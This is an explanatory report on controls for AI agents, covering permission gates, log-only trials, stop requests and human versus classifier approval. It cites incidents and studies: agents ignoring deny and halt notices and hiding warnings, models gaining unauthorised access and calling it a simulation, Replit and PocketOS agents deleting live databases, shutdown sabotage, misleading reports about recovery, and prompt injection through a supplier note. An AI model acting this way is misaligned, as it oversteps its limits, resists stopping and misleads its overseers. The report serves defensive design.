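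*Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on the blog ImperialViolet by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, reports how browsers responded when he made all of these checks return an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 stopped showing a mark of extra verification, a change Langley missed until a reader told him. Chrome 12 on Windows showed an indicator that he expected many people to ignore.

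The browsers were failing open, known in web security as *soft-fail*. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives the reasons. Many hotel networks block all traffic until the guest logs in, and the login page often has its own certificate. A browser that required an answer from the authority could not open that page, so the guest could never log in. Ordinary network faults would also have caused random errors, and an attacker could have disabled thousands of sites by taking down one authority's server.

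Langley objected that soft-fail stopped almost no attacks. To use a revoked certificate, an attacker has to intercept traffic between the victim and the site, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the revocation check too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". They were also slow, with a median of about 300 milliseconds for a successful check, and they revealed to the certificate authority which sites people visited. Langley announced in the same post that Chrome planned to switch them off.

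He made an exception for checks on downloaded programs. Someone who emails a malicious program to a victim usually has no control over the victim's network, so a soft-fail check still makes the attack harder. Macs run such a check on software developers' certificates. The digital-rights group EFF explains that Apple can revoke the certificate of a developer who ships malware, and the program then won't open.

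In November 2020, Apple's checking service failed, and Mac users around the world could not open their apps. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020), apps still opened, unchecked, on Macs with no internet connection. Apple's design let the check fail open when the server was absent, but it did not cover a server that could be reached and did not work properly, so in that case the check in effect failed closed. A payment gate needs a tested response to each of these failures, since its code may handle a slow server differently from a missing one.

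Browser makers eventually replaced most live checks with local lists. Chrome began sending users a list of selected revocations. To hide a listed revocation, an attacker would have to block every update from the moment of revocation, instead of one check during the attack. By 2025, Chrome's list contained about 1% of the four million revocations in force, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Firefox now downloads a compressed record of all of them, at about 300 kilobytes a day, and updates it every 12 hours. It can check this record without contacting an outside server, so the remaining weakness is the record's age.

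Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, shut down its live OCSP service in August 2025. At its peak, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown.

The other replacement was to make certificates expire sooner, as Langley had proposed in 2011. Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt user has been able to choose certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, justifies this option by the unreliability of revocation, and Let's Encrypt leaves revocation addresses out of these certificates. Certificate authorities and browser makers have also agreed to reduce the maximum lifetime of all public certificates from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* gives March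 2026 as the date of the first cut, to 200 days. Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, argued for the change because a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued and becomes less reliable with time. He called revocation-reporting services unreliable and expiry "incredibly reliable".

Expiry is more reliable than revocation because it doesn't depend on a message getting through. An attacker can keep using a revoked certificate by blocking news of the revocation, but blocking a renewal doesn't help, because the old certificate still stops working on schedule.

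Six days of stale authority would be far too long for payments that the company cannot recall. But the company has an easier problem than the browser makers had, because it runs both the gate and the approval server and makes perhaps a few hundred payments a week. It can probably use a live check for large payments, holding the money during an outage, and reserve offline tokens for tasks such as reading invoices. Langley's objection still applies if an attacker, or the agent itself, can interrupt the connection to the approval server, because a gate that fails open would then release the payment.

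### When the label is wrong

A gate can test some of the context directly. For example, it can look up which server a tool call will reach and compare the address with the company's list of live and test systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the actual target before deciding, then confirms at the time of use that the operation reaches it. However, the list records what somebody believed when they wrote it. If an engineer mistakenly connects the test copy of the banking system to the live bank, the gate can still read the copy's label, but the label is wrong.

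In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that began with a mistake of this sort. According to the instructions for each security exercise, the Claude model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth, each model handled the evidence about its surroundings differently.

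Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote during one session that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding session were much more likely than the model in the middle of its task to read them as coming from a real system.

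An internal research model tested at length whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but misjudged its authority to act. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the action, the model went ahead much less often.

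Anthropic described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures, partly because the models' written reasoning referred to a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from a model's stated beliefs. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate independently.

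A gate that relied on the agent's account of its environment would have had the same problem. Anthropic tested a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Reading the instructions would not have helped either, since they contained the false statement. Before the exercise started, someone could have found the error from outside by testing whether the environment could reach the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

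If nobody has run such a test, the gate can treat an unlabelled system as live. In the payment example, mistaking a test system for a live one delays a practice transfer, while the opposite mistake sends $40,000.

### Correct details and authorised details

Parameters are easy to check for form and consistency. A gate can confirm that the amount is below the cap and that the account number has the right length and appears in the supplier register. But these checks may not establish that anyone wanted the action. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *AIRGuard* that an email address can be valid and appear in a document the agent has read without being an authorised recipient.

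Zhou and Zhang deal with this by asking what each source of information may be used to decide. If the user has allowed the agent to write to a partner's contact, the agent may use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice. But an instruction in a document to copy in Bob would add a recipient, and the document has no authority to do that. By the same reasoning, the agent can use the supplier register to fill in the digits that the scanner cut off, but "new bank details" on an invoice cannot override the register.

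Even when a workflow restricts the form of an answer, the gate still has to establish that the source is entitled to give it. For example, a workflow might let a source reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a document is approved for release. The reply contains almost no information, but a "yes" from a source without authority to approve releases can still send a confidential file outside the organization.

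Even the full details of a tool call may not reveal what the tool will do with them. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) took eight harmless tools and built a malicious version of each with the same outward function and description. Their system classified the 16 tools with 88% accuracy by examining their descriptions, low-level operations and effects in mock runs. Analyzing the source code as well exposed more risks but also led the system to block more of the harmless tools. Sixteen tools are too few to predict an error rate, but the experiment shows why a gate cannot rely on a tool's own description.

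### Deriving the rules from the task

A gate can verify that it has loaded the current version of the rules, and it can apply a rule such as the $10,000 limit mechanically. But a company is unlikely to have written a rule for everything an agent might do. Where no rule exists, several recent designs derive permission from the user's request. Zhou and Zhang survey many of these designs, including the first five in this table.

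| Design | What it derives or checks | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Rules, drawn from context that someone has designated as trusted | Which context deserves trust |
| DRIFT | An expected series of tool calls with limits on their details, open to revision during the task | Whether a revision still serves the request |
| Task Shield | Whether each call contributes to the task | Whether a useful action is also a permitted one |
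| MiniScope | The permissions that a proposed plan needs | Whether a less intrusive plan would do |
| Progent | Conditions on each call, with approval required to widen them | Who may approve a wider rule |
| AIRGuard | Authority for each step, taken from the task and the protected policy | How much authority the task implies |

MiniScope leaves open the choice of which plan the agent should follow. Suppose an agent has to write a report from some approved records. It could process them on the company's own machines, or collect a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. Even if software granted only the permissions the outside service needs, the second plan would expose data unnecessarily. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for an adequate plan π whose required permissions A(π) fall within the existing grant G, or A(π) ⊆ G, and to request a wider grant only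 if it finds none.

AIRGuard's principle is "Data can inform; only authority can authorize". For each task, it records who granted the authority, to whom, over which targets, for which kinds of action and for how long. A web page or a tool's output can never count as the grantor. The authority for a single step may be narrower than the authority for the task but never wider. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions. This estimate can make its response stricter but cannot permit an action the task did not cover. The responses range from allowing an action to blocking it, with asking the user and running the action in isolation in between.

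Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two sets of tasks, each containing both ordinary tasks and attacks. On AgentTrap, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for 36.3% of the attacks without a defence and 5.5% with AIRGuard, while its completion rate on ordinary tasks dropped from 88% to 84%. Ordinary task completion dropped further on DTAP-150, which covers work such as finance and law. There, with Claude Haiku 4.5, AIRGuard reduced the attack success rate from 18% to 6%, but the agent finished only 38 of the 50 ordinary tasks, down from 47 without a defence.

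Qin and colleagues also put AIRGuard's policy into a model's instructions without enforcing it. On DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini, this reduced successful attacks from 22% to 17%, while the full gate reduced them to 4%. The instructions did not lower task completion, but the gate lowered it from 86% to 75%.

Some of AIRGuard's successes look much like false blocks. In one AgentTrap case, the attack was meant to make the agent produce a misleading ranking of suppliers. AIRGuard blocked the agent from reading the supplier list but let it read seven other purchasing documents, and the agent never produced the ranking. A legitimate request to compare suppliers might well have started by reading the same list. The attacks that got through mostly looked like normal work. With two GPT models, 17 AgentTrap attacks succeeded, and in 11 of them AIRGuard failed to identify the decisive action as risky.

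ToolGuardian compares each call with a written profile of the task, which leaves less to judgement when the agent acts. The same network access can be acceptable for a weather query but unacceptable after the agent has read private files. In 20 scenarios, formal logical rules, a conventional scoring program and a language model were always right, provided they had the full set of rules. So different kinds of software can apply a task's permissions once someone has written them down. The scenarios don't test how well software writes the profile from an ordinary request.

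That translation still requires interpretation. A manager who tells an agent to "pay our usual suppliers" may or may not mean to include a firm the company has used twice, or a late fee on top of an invoice. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing the user the limits the software has derived and recording the version the user approves, so that later checks enforce the same text. The agent could present a list of 30 suppliers with a maximum amount for each, and the gate could check every payment for an exact match with the list. This works only if the manager reads the list, and people often approve requests without much attention. If the list includes a supplier the manager would have left out, the gate will find a valid approval and send the money.

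## How well do warnings and monitoring work?

A company's first rules for an agent will probably contain mistakes, and a gate that enforces a mistaken rule stops legitimate work. The company can avoid this by recording the agent's actions or warning about them instead of blocking them.

### The case for watching without blocking

A gate can apply only the rules somebody has written, but a recorder can record every action that reaches it, including kinds nobody foresaw. If the payment agent starts emailing suppliers to ask for discounts, no payment rule covers the emails, but they still appear in the log, and the finance manager can decide whether to allow them in future.

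A recorder that runs alongside the work also doesn't halt the business when it breaks. The log has a gap, but suppliers still get paid, whereas a payment gate that fails closed holds every payment while its approval server is down.

Thamilvendhan Munirathinam built three tools on this principle for *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* They show notices to agents that connect to a server. The tool for SSH, a common way to log in to a remote computer, always reports success, so it cannot lock anyone out. Munirathinam ran it on a live server without disrupting the databases and other programs there. The Kubernetes tool fails open, but Kubernetes calls it only for requests that create, change or delete something or open a connection, so it would miss an agent that only reads confidential data.

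Recording may be all a company needs when an action is easy to undo. If an agent puts invoices in the wrong folders, someone who notices later can move them back. This works only if someone reads the record while the action can still be undone, and if the record is accurate. Saltzer and Schroeder worried that an intruder would erase the traces. Tallam's architecture for agents addresses this with tamper-evident records, which make later alterations detectable. It also allows a control to respond with rollback, which reverses an action that has already taken effect.

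### Trying out rules before enforcing them

Monitoring is also a way to test a gate. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a trial mode called LOG_ONLY for the rules that control agents' tool calls. In this mode, the rule checker records whether it would have allowed or denied each call but doesn't enforce the decision, according to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*. An administrator can put all the rules in this mode, or test one new rule while the others continue to block. Enforcement is the default, unlike in HashiCorp's Sentinel, but AWS recommends on the settings screen that administrators test in log-only mode first "to avoid unintended denials", according to Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*.

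Suppose the company tests its $10,000 rule for a month without enforcing it. The log shows that the gate would have stopped 40 of 300 payments, and a clerk finds that 35 of those were rent and tax payments that the finance manager had approved on paper. Enforcing the rule would have made the company miss its rent. The company can now add the paper approvals to the approval system before switching the rule on.

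The clerk's work is essential because the log lists the actions the rule would have blocked without showing which of them should have been allowed. A trial also provides little evidence about rare events. If no fraud occurs during a month-long trial, the results cannot show whether the rule would catch it.

A log-only trial also doesn't show how the agent would respond to a refusal. In log-only mode, the $40,000 payment goes through and the agent moves on to the next invoice. Under enforcement, the agent would be refused and might split the payment into five smaller ones. The company would need to test the agent's response with enforcement on, preferably in a copy of the system that cannot move money.

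### Asking an agent to stay out

A warning can go to a person or to the agent. Munirathinam tested warning agents with the *Recuse Signal*, a short standard notice that a server sends to any agent that connects. It works like robots.txt, the file a website uses to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages. An agent with a valid login can ignore the notice, and Munirathinam describes it as a cooperative control that provides no security against an agent that does.

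The notice contains one of four directives: withdraw (*deny*), slow down (*throttle*), acknowledge the notice and carry on (*warn*), or, for an agent that is already working, stop (*halt*).

In the first experiment, agents had to log in to a server and report how full its disk was. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each had five trials per condition, and Claude Code had two. Every agent withdrew when it saw the deny notice, and the two GPT models completed the task every time when there was no notice. Munirathinam then told the agents in their instructions that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time.

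Munirathinam considers GPT-4o's response arguably correct if the operator was authorised. But the agent's only evidence of authorisation was a sentence in its instructions, which could have been false. The notice left each model to decide which of two unverified texts had more authority, and the models decided differently.

A larger experiment used the same disk task with five models and 20 trials for each directive. The table includes its results for deny and warn, and results from two other experiments on stopping partway through a task.

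| Model | Withdrew at a deny notice | Mentioned a warn notice to the operator | Stopped at a halt request during a server check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | Not tested |

Excluding Llama, 82.5% of agents honoured the deny notice overall, with rates from 55% to 100% depending on the model. Llama also had 20 trials per directive, but in many of them it produced garbled output and never registered the notice. The table counts only the trials in which it did register the notice, so its zeros are weak evidence about whether it would obey.

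The agents distinguished between the directives. No agent withdrew in the 176 trials where it registered a throttle or warn notice. But throttle had no measurable effect on how many commands the agents ran. The task was a poor test of throttling, since an agent that needs only one command has no further commands to slow down.

No agent told the operator about the warning in any of the 100 warn trials. Llama never registered the warning in 12 of them, but in the other 88 the agent saw it and carried on. The operator received a figure for disk space but no indication that the server had a notice against automated visitors. A company that wants its accounts clerk to see a warning about a $40,000 payment should therefore send it to the clerk directly, because the clerk may never see a warning that the gate returns only to the agent.

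### Asking a running agent to stop

To test halt requests, Munirathinam asked agents to run a health check on a server, which took several commands to measure disk use, memory and load. After the first or second command, a halt request appeared either at the end of the command's output, where a server could realistically put it, or as a message in the agent's conversation.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of the 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. No agent mentioned the request to stop when it was in the command output. When it appeared more prominently, in the conversation, all 20 agents mentioned it, often at the end of their report, but still finished the task.

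Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently on the same task. It stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the request appeared in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini had complied with the login notice least often of the four main models, so a company could not have predicted its response to a halt from its response to a deny.

Continuing did no damage in this experiment, because the commands only read information. The results don't show what the same models would do if the halt arrived halfway through a batch of payments.

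The final experiment compared requests with enforcement on a simulated task. To enforce the halt, Munirathinam ran each of six models inside a program that read every tool result and ended the session as soon as a halt line appeared. The agents stopped in all 120 trials with enforcement and in 23% of trials without it. Most of the stops without enforcement came from Gemini, which stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models stopped in 8 of 100 combined. Without enforcement, the agents took 195 further actions after the request to halt.

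Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design. The model gets no further turn after the halt line appears, so it cannot refuse. In the experiment, the wrapper worked with six real models, and ordinary output never triggered it in 60 trials without a halt. These results do not cover an agent that runs outside the wrapper. The wrapper also reacts to text in tool results, so anyone who can put the halt line on a web page could stop an agent that reads the page.

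Most of these models are now old. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations. The newest model in the set, Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials. The largest experiment cited in *The Law of Stop*, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, also dates from 2025. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current agents. A company that relies on requests would have to test its own model, and test again whenever it switches to another.

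### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes tools for writing and running programs. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Lemkin's posts as reported by Fortune (2025).

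The freeze was advisory because the agent had instructions to make no changes but kept a working connection to the live database. The agent later wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and ignored instructions to wait for human approval.

The agent also told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not restore the data. That was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. If he had believed it, he might have abandoned recoverable data, so a company that monitors its agents needs a record that the agents do not write.

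Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a change that would "prevent this categorically", in a statement quoted by The Stack. Replit apps had used a single database for both testing and live customer data, according to Lemkin's own site, SaaStr. Replit began giving each app a separate test database and restricting the agent to it. The company also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, and Tessl reports that Replit has since released this mode.

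According to Replit's documentation as of December 2026, the agent cannot modify the production database, which holds live data, and can read that data only through a separate copy. Some of the agent's work still reaches the production database. For example, if the agent removes a column from the test database, Replit makes the same change in production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data, offers a test on a copy and waits for the user's approval. Someone who deletes the whole production database by mistake has seven days to ask for it back.

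Replit therefore replaced an instruction with a control that stops direct changes, and added a waiting period for one kind of mistake that can still happen. The guarantee covers databases that Replit manages, but Replit warns in its documentation that an app may instead use an outside database whose address the user has stored in the project.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, which hosted them.

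The founder, Jer Crane, gave a fuller account in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when its login details did not match what the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete live data.

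Crane wrote that the project had explicit safety rules. After the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed only the test environment would be affected. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Railway confirms the essential facts. The request was authenticated, so Railway's system carried it out. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

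An alert would have been of little use, because somebody would have had to notice it, understand it and cancel the token within the nine seconds the deletion took. Even that might not have helped, because the agent had already sent the only request it needed. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but up to 67 times as long as the deletion.

People have a slightly better chance of stopping an agent that does damage in many small steps. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. If it worked at a steady pace, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about two-thirds of the files, but someone would have had to be watching at the time.

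Railway already had a protection that would have given Crane time. A customer who deleted a volume through its website could undo the deletion for 48 hours. When a program sent the same instruction through Railway's *API*, the interface for software, the deletion was immediate, although a program can make the same mistake much faster than a person. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

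Railway changed this within days. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, deletions through the API and deletions of backups now also wait 48 hours. Railway also recovered PocketOS's data, but Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether that was possible and had restored a three-month-old copy in the meantime. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were.

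Under the new rule, the deletion still goes ahead if nobody objects, so the rule is not a halting control as defined here. But it gives people 48 hours to react, 19,200 times as long as PocketOS had. Crane noticed the problem within minutes, so that would have been more than enough. Abdelwahab describes the general approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

Railway's delay applies to the deletion of whole volumes. It does not intercept ordinary database commands, which an agent or a person can use to delete a database's contents after logging in. A customer who lost data this way asked Railway for the same help that PocketOS had received. The reply was that this was a different scenario without the same safeguards (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*).

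Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes restrict the holder to a workspace, a project or an environment, but not to a single kind of operation, such as managing web addresses. A token restricted to the test environment would have prevented this deletion.

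### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Both companies were small users of someone else's platform, and neither had staff watching for alerts. Citigroup's London trading business had warnings, a confirmation screen and two teams responsible for monitoring trades as they happened, but on 2 May 2022 none of them stopped a mistaken order. A person made the mistake, but the controls resemble those that companies now use for agents.

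The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. The system could not get the price from an outside data feed, so it used a price of −1, multiplied it by 58 million units, and displayed −58,000,000. This looked like the sale that the trader intended. A blank field would at least have given the trader a reason to look again.

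The system had *hard blocks*, which a trader could not override, and *soft blocks*, which a trader could override to let the order continue. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that at 08:56 a single box appeared with 711 messages, 65 of them hard blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest. The system cancelled the orders with hard blocks and let the others continue.

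| Control | What it did to the mistaken basket |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| 646 soft-block messages | The trader overrode them all with one click |
| Confirmation screen | Showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" |
| Entry checks in the trading system | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| 284 alerts to a monitoring desk | Nobody escalated them |
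| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| The trader's own check of the desk's exposure | Led to the cancellation of everything that remained |

Controls that acted without asking anyone stopped or suspended orders worth about $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, while the soft blocks and alerts stopped nothing. A soft block is strictly a halting control, like Sentinel's "soft mandatory" level, but these worked as warnings in practice because the person who had made the mistake cleared 646 messages with one click. The PRA concluded that traders could click through the soft blocks "with ease".

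Poor design explains part of this failure. The message most likely to expose the error was a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million. Because of the same missing data, it could not display the total and said only that the value "cannot be found". Poor design does less to explain why the confirmation screen failed, since it showed a correct total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. Even a clear and accurate warning can therefore fail, although one trader's mistake cannot show how often people miss such warnings.

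Real-time monitoring did no better. The 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million, appeared within six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually monitored outside clients' orders. As share prices fell, the covering desk phoned other traders and checked the news for a cause, but didn't connect the fall to Citigroup's own order. A second team used software that had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

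By then the trader had cancelled the order. The trader noticed at 09:07 that the desk's exposure was wrong, and the cancellation went through at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, at an average of about $100 million a minute, and a major European share index had fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators later fined it a total of about £62 million.

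Those 14 minutes suggest how long people take to react in a well-staffed business that expects trouble. Reacting in that time limited the loss only because the trading system was designed to spread the sale over the whole day. If it had sent every order at once, as the PocketOS agent in effect did, the trader would have found the mistake after the sale was complete.

The hard blocks also had faults. The limit on a single order was $2 billion, 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far, but Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA found that such a block would have cancelled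 the entire order.

Within eleven days, Citigroup added a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion in total. It also cut the limit on single orders to $250 million, returned the price threshold to 5%, and introduced a hard block on orders that are too large relative to a share's usual trading volume. A mistaken $3 billion basket would still fall below the new total limit, so if each order in it was small enough to pass the other blocks, someone would again have to read the warnings to stop it.

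## Do people or AI reviewers make better gatekeepers?

An approval prompt stops an agent until a person approves the action, but if that person approves everything, the prompt works only as a warning, as Citigroup's soft blocks did.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most prompts probably concern routine commands, and even an attentive person would approve nearly all of those. OpenAI's AI reviewer, Auto-review, approves an even larger share of requests, about 99%. Finding out whether a person or an AI reviewer would stop dangerous actions requires testing them with such actions.

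### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

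The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one side stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

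Using a person as a second line of defence would have added little protection. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests closely after approving dozens of harmless ones. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so part of the decline could come from people who click quickly and reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue is also only part of the problem, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

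Anthropic sells the product it tested and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer guarding a live database. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side rejected in this experiment, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%. These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often people generally catch dangerous actions, but they probably don't account for a gap of 800 commands to 6. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

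Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the result depends on the model's grading.

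### What people notice when an agent asks

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. The figures don't measure the same thing, because a user may reject a plan that is safe but clumsy or incomplete. But people who reject a plan have usually read enough of it to disagree. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the agent intends to do, so the user doesn't have to work that out before comparing it with what they wanted.

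A reviewer can't always tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information. Most products instead show a raw command on a single line.

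Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of a prompt matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompt designs.

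| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

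Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain, because the range around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points between the last two designs included zero. With the best prompt, people took twice as long to answer as with the short one and still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert, unlike an accounts clerk who sees one bad payment a year.

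A clear prompt also cannot make people reject an action they are happy to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, even though it had fewer harmless actions to review.

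*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concluded from a simulation that showing fewer prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. In Yan's experiment, the model kept the prompts that mattered, but people still approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. In the filtered group, 84% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 30% approved a public post announcing that the user was away.

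When a finance manager approves a $40,000 payment, that approval can itself create the authority for it, even if nobody had planned the payment. An AI reviewer, by contrast, can only judge whether someone has already given permission.

### How Claude Code's classifier reaches a verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how the classifier makes this judgement. An action goes through up to five steps:

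1. Fixed rules release actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. They also release actions that the user has allowed in advance, unless the permission is broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review, because people can inspect them later in the project's version history.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
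4. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no to blocking the action, with an instruction to block if in doubt. A "no" releases the action.
5. If the answer is "yes", the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning through the case before it decides. The second verdict is final.

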